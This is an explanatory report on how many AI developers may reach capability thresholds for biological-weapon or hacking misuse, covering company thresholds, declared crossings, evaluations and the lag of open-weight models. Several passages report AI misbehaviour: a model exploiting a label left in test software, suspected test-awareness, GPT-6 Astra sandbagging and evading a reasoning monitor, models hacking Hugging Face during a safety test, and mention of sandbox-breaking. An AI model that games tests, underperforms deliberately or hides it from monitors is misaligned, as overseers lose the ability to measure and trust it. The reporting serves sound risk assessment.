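# When dozens of AI developers may have models capable of catastrophic misuse

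## What would it mean for dozens of developers to have such models?

Chatbots, coding assistants and similar AI systems run on models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an organisation produces through training, a long computation on text and other data. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. So far, only a few organisations have trained models that they or government testers judge capable of seriously helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. Many people who work on AI policy expect the number of such organisations to grow, perhaps to dozens, but it is unclear when.

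The date matters because oversight is much easier with only a few companies. Officials can meet four firms, and testers can examine each new model before its release. With thirty firms in several countries, that arrangement probably breaks down somewhere. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, expects any given capabilities to get cheaper over time, which brings in more developers and makes it less likely that all of them follow the same practices. (Karnofsky helped to devise the safety commitments that AI companies now publish. He is married to the president of Anthropic, one of those companies, and discloses a financial interest in it and in its rival OpenAI.) Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that overseeing ever-smaller developers would be difficult and undesirable, and that some developers will leave safeguards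 off whatever the rest do. Their example is the French company Mistral, which released some of its models without safeguards so that users could test and refine their own. Neither paper gives a number of developers at which oversight fails, and there may be no sharp threshold.

### The terms

Catastrophic misuse means people deliberately using an AI model to cause mass deaths or damage on a national scale. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on the largest AI developers, uses a similar category, "catastrophic risk". AGORA's copy of the law sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident, which is low for a national catastrophe. The law is narrower than the definition used here on hacking, because it covers a cyberattack only where the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. A gang that directs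 a model step by step falls outside that clause.

Uplift is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with a model than with other tools such as web search. Karnofsky describes an ideal experiment for measuring uplift, though nobody could actually run it. Determined people with no deep expertise would get basic equipment and some money, and would try to produce and release a particular weapon. Half of them would also get the model, and the uplift would be the difference between the two groups' success rates. He suggests we should worry if a model helps enough to give a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, a better than 10 percent chance of success.

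A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or government treats a model as dangerous without extra safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that twelve companies had published safety policies as of December 2025, and nine of them set such thresholds. The thresholds are worded differently. OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry compares the help a novice gets from the model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares against a baseline without generative AI and looks for additional expected harm at severe scale. Anthropic's threshold, in the version METR quotes, is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, with no baseline year specified. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but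 not another's, so a proper count has to apply a single threshold to every developer instead of adding up companies' own declarations.

That line also has to stay fixed. The frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date, keeps moving, and much regulation follows it. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, though according to its preamble, models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner explains why a fixed line is the harder half of the problem. Training the best model in the world costs more each year, while matching any fixed level of performance costs less. She asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end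 up scrutinising anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear controls never faced this problem. They were enormously costly, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out, but governments could at least somewhat enforce them because a weapon depends on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

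Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and cut people off, but anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such a release one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are out. The developer also can't see what people do with the model. Users can fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and then pass the altered copy on. One of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models itself, so this description comes partly from people with an interest in open release.

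### Twenty-four developers and three dates

A developer is an organisation that trains a model, or substantially retrains one, and controls the resulting weights. "Dozens" means at least 24 independent developers, each controlling the weights of a model past the threshold in question. Subsidiaries of one group count as one developer, and so does a joint project. The European Union treats joint projects in roughly the same way. According to the law firm Freshfields, the responsible party is typically the consortium's coordinator, or sometimes the consortium itself.

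"Dozens" means at least 24 developers, though nothing special happens when the 24th joins the other 23. That number is realistic. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2024 about 29 organisations had trained models with more computation than GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained in 2020. This is a precedent for how many developers might reach a given level, but computation is a poor proxy for dangerous ability, so it is little guide to how quickly dozens might have models capable of catastrophic misuse.

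Three dates need separate names. The *first crossing* is the day the first developer's model reaches the threshold. The *24th crossing* is the day the 24th developer's does. The *open release* is the day anyone at all can download the weights of a model past the threshold. It is easy to run these together. Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, expects a few developers to match a dangerous model and then considerably more, which is a forecast about crossings. But the event his title refers to is the open release, and that takes only one company. (DeepSeek is a Chinese developer that had published a strong open-weight model a few months earlier.)

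An invented timeline shows how far apart the dates can fall.

| Month | Invented event | Developers past the threshold | Who can run such a model on their own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Company A finds that its new closed model is past the threshold (*first crossing*) | 1 | A |
| 6 | B and C follow, also with closed models | 3 | A, B and C |
| 10 | D catches up and publishes its weights (*open release*) | 4 | Anyone with the hardware |
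| 20 | Seven more firms cross, some by heavily retraining D's model | 11 | Anyone with the hardware |
| 34 | Thirteen more cross (*24th crossing*) | 24 | Anyone with the hardware |

An official who tracked only the number of developers would see four at month 10 and might think the serious problem was two years away, even though a would-be attacker would already have what he needed from D. The events could also happen in a different order. If the first developer to cross publishes its weights at once, the first crossing and the open release happen on the same day. If all 24 keep their models closed and secure, the open release never happens. Keeping them secure is not trivial. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began offering it to researchers on request, according to Bernardi and colleagues, and a leak like that brings the open release forward without anyone having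 decided on it.

Tse and colleagues note that anyone who downloads one of the largest open-weight models still needs substantial computing power and technical skill to run and fine-tune it, so the added risk at the frontier is concentrated among well-resourced attackers. It's unclear how reassuring this is, because a single capable group can fine-tune a model and distribute the result, after which other people need only the hardware to run it.

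GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, may already be the open release for hacking. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) judges that it reached the level of hacking ability for which Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos had caused alarm in April 2026. This is one commentator's judgment, and Lambert, who follows open models closely, says he is not an expert on hacking. He originally added that even an accidental release of Mythos would have left the world more or less fine. By 30 October, after a wave of critical software flaws had come to light, he largely stood by this but was nervous about it. Whether or not he is right about the harm, the argument is about one downloadable model and has little to do with the number of developers.

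The date when a 24th developer crosses the threshold still matters after an open release, because it indicates how many separate organisations will be deciding on the safeguards, security and release of their next models. Each higher threshold has its own three dates.

### Who counts as a developer

Suppose a firm downloads an open-weight model that is already past the threshold and fine-tunes it to answer customers' questions. The firm now controls dangerous weights, but it did nothing to make them dangerous. The European Commission's *General FAQ*, non-binding guidance on the EU's AI Act, counts such a firm as the provider of a model only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Training compute is the amount of calculation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). If the firm cannot find or estimate the original figure,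 Freshfields explains, the cutoff for models in the Act's "systemic risk" class is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

A rule based on compute works well enough for most firms, though it misses a firm that lifts a harmless model over the threshold with modest but clever retraining. So "substantially retrains" has to cover any firm that either passes the one-third mark or brings a model over the threshold for the first time. Stripping the refusals out of a model already over the threshold may do real harm, but the model's open release had already made that harm possible, so it adds no developer to the count.

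A laboratory that never releases its model still counts, because its staff can misuse the model, a thief can copy the weights, and the laboratory can later decide to release it. SB 53 covers purely internal use and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks it creates. The European Commission, by contrast, treats internal use as placing a model on the market only where that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights. Outsiders may not know about an unreleased model, so any public count is a minimum. When Anthropic announced a model with possible bioweapons relevance in 2025, Adler observed that another company might already have had an equally capable one without disclosing it.

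State programmes are harder still. A government agency that trains its own model is a developer, and a state that uses the model for a devastating attack is engaged in catastrophic misuse. But governments have little reason to announce such work, and SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. An agency that only obtains a copy of a company's weights, by agreement or by theft, holds the model but is not a developer, and neither is a criminal group that steals them. This is a weakness of counting developers, since theft can spread control over a dangerous model without changing the count.

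Specialised biology models, which researchers train on genetic or protein sequences to design new ones, may escape both sets of rules. A "foundation model" under SB 53 must be trained on broad data and able to do a wide range of tasks, and the Commission's usual test is whether a model can generate language, or images or video from text. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's commentary on the report of the same name, describes researchers who used biology models to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, and warns that frontier developers' safeguards do nothing about open tools already in circulation. Only some companies address these models in their policies. According to METR, G42, an Emirati firm, mentions biological design tools in its policy but acknowledges that there is less research on how to evaluate them.

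It seems best to list these models separately. A design tool extends what a trained biologist can make, whereas many of the companies' thresholds concern a general model that helps a novice through the work. A single list might reach 24 models even if none of them could help a novice in this way.

### Why hacking and biology need separate timelines

A biological attack requires materials, a laboratory, people with the skills to do the work and a way to release the result, whereas a cyberattack can take place entirely in software. Karnofsky thinks tight enough restrictions on key inputs, such as made-to-order DNA, might make biological weapons infeasible even for people with expert advice, and Adler acknowledges that obtaining materials may be a bigger obstacle than he assumes. A model that has crossed a biology threshold may therefore be available for some time without leading to an attack.

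Hacking also has intermediate steps. Lambert describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to put the site online and draw victims to it, but neither step requires a laboratory.

The defences differ as much. A software maker can often patch a flaw soon after learning of it, and defenders can search for flaws with the same models that attackers use. Getting hospitals, utilities and everyone else to install the patch takes longer. The defences Toner lists for biology are larger undertakings: screening of DNA orders, disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines that manufacturers can scale up quickly. Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability the "adaptation buffer". A buffer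 of the same length could therefore be long enough for one danger and much too short for the other.

The quality of the evidence also differs greatly between hacking and biology. For hacking, some of it comes from the real world. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press notice for an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that underground marketplaces now sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires. The review itself, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, draws less certain conclusions about biology. According to a summary by Inside Privacy, a legal news site, models can write laboratory instructions and troubleshoot experiments, but it remains substantially uncertain how much this adds to real-world risk, given the practical barriers to producing a weapon.

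Researchers can narrow that uncertainty only by indirect means. The options Karnofsky describes range from laboratory trials with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, which are slow and expensive, to written questions on chemistry and biology, which are cheap. The questions are strictly easier than the real task, so a poor score is reassuring, but a good score is only weak evidence that a model could help with that task. A biology crossing may therefore rest on a developer's admission that it *cannot rule out* dangerous help, as Anthropic's did in 2025, and a date based on such an admission could easily be wrong by a model generation or more.

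## Which developers have reached dangerous capability levels so far?

By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both declared that some of their models had passed a threshold for dangerous help with biological weapons. OpenAI had also rated several models at the highest hacking level in its policy. Z.AI has probably reached a dangerous level of hacking capability too, if Lambert's judgment of its GLM-5.3 model is right. It is unclear whether most other developers have reached dangerous levels, partly because each company decides for itself what to test and announce.

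### What the thresholds say

OpenAI's policy has two relevant capability levels. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", in the wording METR quotes, and needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it. In biology, a High model can give a novice meaningful help with a known threat. A Critical model can either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, when connected to the right equipment, complete the entire process of engineering a biological agent itself, without human intervention.

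OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, lists two ways a model can reach Critical in hacking. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

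Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. They roughly replace two older thresholds, CBRN-3, which concerned help to people with basic technical backgrounds, and CBRN-4, which concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons shortly before its *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August, so its verdicts on novel weapons from before and after the change aren't quite comparable. For hacking, its "Tier 2" is a model that can run operations "completely and autonomously", inventing new attack methods and adapting to keep its access.

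Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. To set them, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the minimum abilities a model would need for each. Its first level for biological, chemical and similar weapons covers helping people with low to medium resources.

The baseline in each policy will matter more as the number of developers grows. Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. On a literal reading, a model that only matches five others already on the market does not uniquely enable anything, so the sixth developer to reach a dangerous level might never have to declare it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoid this problem by using fixed baselines.

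Twenty companies have promised to publish policies of this kind by joining the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an agreement from a 2024 summit in Seoul. Of the twelve companies in METR's survey, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA set no capability thresholds, and only eight set conditions for halting a model's development. The policies also differ in how much they depend on judgment. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, while Microsoft uses written descriptions to grade its models from low to critical.

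### How a company decides that a model has crossed

OpenAI used four written tests to check whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the High level in biology. The company assumes that a novice's main obstacle is a lack of laboratory skill, including techniques that researchers learn at the bench and rarely write down, so most of the questions involve working out what went wrong in an experiment.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
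|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten lab knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the thresholds are roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. For the test of unwritten knowledge, OpenAI set the threshold at the score someone would get by giving the most common expert answer to each question.

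Astra passed three of the four tests, but it passed the test of unwritten knowledge only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI does this because it trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, and a model that refuses may well be able to answer. The adjusted score is therefore an upper bound. OpenAI also suspects that two of the tests Astra passed have become too easy to be informative. It decided to treat the model as High as a precaution, but said that laboratory studies might eventually change that conclusion.

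Astra fell short on all four tests for the Critical level. In one, it had to predict how single changes to a human protein would affect the protein's function, and it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI concedes that these thresholds are hard to set, and for three of the tests it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The tests can also be flawed. In an older one, which OpenAI is now retiring, some versions of the model used a label left in the test's software to work out how many correct answers there were.

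Anthropic's decisions involve at least as much judgment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the company that its November 2026 model, Claude Mythos 5.2, falls short of CB-2, but he asks what result would have changed the company's mind. He calls such assessments "a function of vibes". The complaint is reasonable, because unless a company says beforehand which results would count as crossing a threshold, outsiders can't check its verdict or apply the same standard to other developers' models.

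### The declared crossings

| Date | Model | What its developer declared |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Could not rule out the novice threshold for biology; added safeguards as a precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | High in biology, as a precaution |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | High in biology, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | High in hacking, as a precaution |
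| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 models (OpenAI) | High in both, Critical in neither |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Critical in hacking; High in biology, as a precaution |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | CB-2 not reached; Tier 2 in hacking not reached |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | Critical in hacking |
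| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (OpenAI) | Critical in hacking, High in biology |

Developers made the early biology declarations without being sure that their models had reached dangerous capability levels. In an Anthropic trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with Claude Opus 4 did about 2.5 times as well as those without it. This was below the fivefold improvement that Anthropic had set as its sign of serious risk, but the company still felt unable to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI "decided to treat" GPT-5 as High, while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

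In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 models could find flaws and build parts of an attack but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-protected target on their own. Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold for hacking, this time without describing the rating as a precaution. The first Critical rating in hacking came about seven months after the first High rating.

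Anthropic has never declared a Tier 2 crossing. This doesn't necessarily mean that its models are weaker at hacking than OpenAI's, because the two companies word their thresholds differently. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2 in two versions, with stricter safeguards on the widely available one, Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on Epoch AI's general index of ability, according to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The index covers much more than hacking, so the similar scores are weak evidence about hacking ability.

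The count excludes two other declarations from November because neither concerns an ability to help with an attack. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in "AI self-improvement", and Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for automating AI research. Either capability may bring more dangerous models sooner.

### Does a crossing mean real ability?

In hacking tests, Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI thinks this overstates the model's ability, because some of the flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead exploited a different one that it recalled. OpenAI put together a second set of flaws that all became public between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. Astra did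 much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws during the test.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has provided some outside confirmation of this. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*, and Mozilla has begun to release fixes. Anthropic's model has also found flaws in Firefox. A Mozilla engineer quoted in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) said that Mythos 5.2 had made roughly twice as many discoveries as the previous version.

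During a safety test in July 2026, OpenAI's models also autonomously hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. None of this caused damage on a national scale, and finding a browser flaw is only the beginning of a serious attack. But the models have done much of what the hacking thresholds describe, against real targets.

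There is much less evidence in biology. The best direct evidence is a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in 2025 and Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. Some could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. The main measure was how many people completed the central series of tasks. Only 5.2 percent of those with models did, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people with models and five without.

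Across the separate tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range that included no effect. So the trial found no clear benefit, but it was too small to rule out a useful one.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, and the research institute RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, so both bad advice and a lack of hands-on skill held the novices back. This makes the result less reassuring, because a developer can correct bad advice in its next model but can do much less about a user's lack of hands-on skill.

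The trial is also limited because its participants used models from mid-2025, about the time of OpenAI's first High declaration. The result therefore fits the view that the early declarations were precautions, but it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. As of October 2026, nobody appeared to have published a comparable trial with newer models.

Test scores have risen since. Experts average about 22 percent on SecureBio's virology test, which is also the source of OpenAI's virology questions. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of spring 2025, scored 43.8 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). But novices in the laboratory were getting no clear benefit from models of o3's generation, even though o3 had already scored twice the experts' average, so it is hard to know how much another 17 points would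 help them.

SecureBio found no large jump in capability in GPT-6.2 Astra. The model did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on virology and worse on molecular biology. Without its biological safeguards, it was also slightly worse at getting past the checks that companies run on DNA orders.

Models have made clearer progress on work they do themselves. In one SecureBio test, a model has to rebuild published biological AI tools using only the papers that describe them. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 69 percent of the published tools' performance and GPT-6 Astra reached 83 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 78 and 107 percent, depending on the task. This is skilled computer work, though, and probably helps a trained biologist much more than a beginner.

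Anthropic's exercise with expert teams supports the same conclusion. The teams used Mythos 5.2 on a demanding research task, which for some of them involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants in that group, 13 said they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Yet the graders thought the plans were unlikely to work, and no team using this model or an earlier one has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

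OpenAI ran a more open-ended test on GPT-6.2 Astra. It gave two leading experts in pandemic science a version of the model without safeguards and asked them to play an adversary with no specialised knowledge who is looking for dangerous ideas. They found that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats (quoted in Turner 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). Another outside group, Sequitur Research, had the model simulate several weeks of laboratory work and found large improvements. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, and OpenAI has not yet worked out what score would be worrying.

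Mowshowitz suspects that the model did worse on some of these tests because it detected that it was being tested. He has no proof, and the mixed results may simply mean that progress in biology has been slow. But his suspicion is plausible. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. A low score from a recent model is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

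*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a War on the Rocks article by a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, argues that AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, for example to evade current drugs. But the tools can't invent a virus from scratch, and making one still requires materials from the biological supply chain. This fits the test results fairly well. The models of 2026 seem to give real help to people with training, but the thresholds that developers have declared in biology are mostly about novices, and nobody has yet shown in a laboratory that novices benefit much.

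### Who else may have crossed?

The table shows where eleven leading developers stood in early December 2026. A dash does not indicate whether a company had reached a dangerous capability level. The company may have published a result, kept one private or run no test.

| Developer | Policy with thresholds (December 2025) | Biology | Hacking | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | High, as a precaution (says OpenAI) | Critical (says OpenAI) | SecureBio on biology; Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute on hacking |
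| Anthropic | Yes | CB-1 (says Anthropic) | Below Tier 2 (says Anthropic) | SecureBio on virology; METR, Frontier Design and the UK AI Security Institute before release |
| Z.AI | No | – | About the level of Claude Mythos (says Lambert) | Epoch AI on hacking |
| Google, Meta, xAI | Yes | – | – | – |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot, Xiaomi | No | – | – | – |

For eleven developers and two kinds of danger, there are 22 questions about whether a developer has reached a dangerous capability level. Only five have any kind of answer, and four of those answers are the developer's own judgment.

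*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from the nonprofit SecureBio, provides some outside evidence on a wider group of developers. It repeatedly tested models from ten developers on hazardous and harmless biology questions and recorded which questions they refused. This measures how well the safeguards work, not how capable the models are. A model might refuse everything and still be very dangerous in the hands of someone who can remove its refusals, while another might answer freely because it knows nothing useful.

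Outsiders who want to test a model's capabilities directly depend on the developer's goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators "have to stay on their good side", and some testers said they now get days with a model instead of weeks. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, sent OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. Even in that time, it found a serious problem. With one layer of safeguards switched off, an early version refused only 2 percent of requests for help getting past checks on DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them.

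For biology, the low count of developers past the threshold is two, OpenAI and Anthropic. It would be zero if counting a developer required proof that its model helps novices do better in a laboratory. The high count is eleven, because the evidence above doesn't rule out any of the other nine developers in the table. Including developers outside the table could raise it further.

For hacking, the number of developers depends on the threshold used. Only OpenAI has declared that one of its models passed the company's own Critical threshold, so the strict count is one. If the threshold is the level at which Claude Mythos caused alarm in April 2026, the low count is three (Anthropic, OpenAI and, in Lambert's judgment, Z.AI) and the high count is again eleven.

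The figure of eleven mostly reflects missing information, but the age of each line suggests where the true numbers lie. The hacking line dates only from April 2026, so the true number for hacking is probably still close to three. The biology line dates from July 2025, when OpenAI first treated a model, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology. Any developer whose model now matches ChatGPT agent in biology is also past that line. Other companies have had well over a year to catch up, so the true number for biology is probably well above two.

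## How long do other developers take to match the leaders?

On most recent measurements, the best open-weight models reach a given level of ability four to eight months after the leading closed models. This lag applies only to whichever follower is doing best at the time. The tenth or twentieth developer takes longer, and there is much less data on how much longer. The evidence on lags in biology is mostly indirect.

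### How testers measure a lag

Testers give a follower's model a set of tasks and record its score. They then find the earliest leading model that scored at least as well on the same tasks. The lag is the time between the two models' release dates.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured the lag in hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so the lag was a little over four months.

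AISI grades the 70 tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts per task, each limited to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels, but with only eight expert tasks, the test could easily miss a difference at the expert level.

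AISI also runs longer tests, in which a model has to attack a simulated network from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", uses a corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, which makes the lag nearly seven months.

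AISI's published range of four to seven months comes from these two kinds of test. AISI gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has only a few. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls on one lacks the hacking skill for the next step or can't sustain a long task. The networks have no active defenders, so results on them don't show how a model would do against a well-protected target.

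### The published lags

AISI estimated from earlier internal tests that open-weight models from January to September 2025 were six to ten months behind the frontier, so the lag in hacking seems to have shortened.

Epoch AI's general index, which combines scores from many tests into one number, shows no such trend. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were three months behind on average. By May 2026, it put the average since January at four months, a small change that may be noise. It also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

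The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a government testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model's overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 therefore lags by about six months in overall ability and about four months in hacking.

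CAISI gets these comparisons from item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty. This lets CAISI compare models that haven't all taken the same tests. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91 percent of the time.

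Lyptus Research, a private firm, used another method to compare models' hacking abilities. Ten security professionals helped it estimate how long tasks take people, and it then found the length of task that each model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones on 291 tasks. Since 2024, the length of task that leading models can handle has also doubled about every 5.7 months, so the best open model can manage tasks about half as long as the best closed one can.

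The most recent figure is for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models on Epoch's hacking index, and that the best closed models had reached the same level six to seven months earlier.

| Tester | Ability | Followers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best open-weight models, to October 2025 | 3 |
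| Epoch AI | General | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | General | Chinese models, since 2023 | 7 (range 4–14) |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI | Hacking | Open-weight models, January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | Hacking | Open models, 2026 | 5.7 |
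| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

People with only a home computer wait longer, because the largest open-weight models need far more hardware than a home computer has. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

### Why the figures disagree

Epoch found a longer lag in hacking than in general ability, while CAISI found the opposite. The choice of tests probably explains some of this disagreement. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems and Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview 80.1. An index that gives more weight to mathematics will therefore show a much shorter lag than one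 that gives more weight to PortBench. The lag differs again for visual reasoning, where open-weight models were about seven months behind on an Epoch test about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

Government tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, show how much one model's measured lag can vary. On AISI's short hacking tasks, it was five months behind. On The Last Ones, it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and wasn't a leading model in hacking. CAISI put its general ability about eight months behind the frontier.

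The testers also choose different models to compare with the leaders. Epoch's averages track whichever open-weight model is strongest at the time, while CAISI's figures describe one particular model. A country or company can be well behind on average and still occasionally release a model very close to the frontier.

The estimates are also quite uncertain statistically. Epoch gives each model a range of plausible scores, and for recent models the range is often about ten points wide, which is about as much as leading models gained between April 2025 and March 2026. Comparisons between models are probably more reliable than this suggests, since much of the uncertainty seems to shift all the scores up or down together. But a difference of one month between two published lags isn't worth much attention.

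### How Mythos-level hacking spread in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Vetted defenders got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. In three of ten attempts, it also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done.

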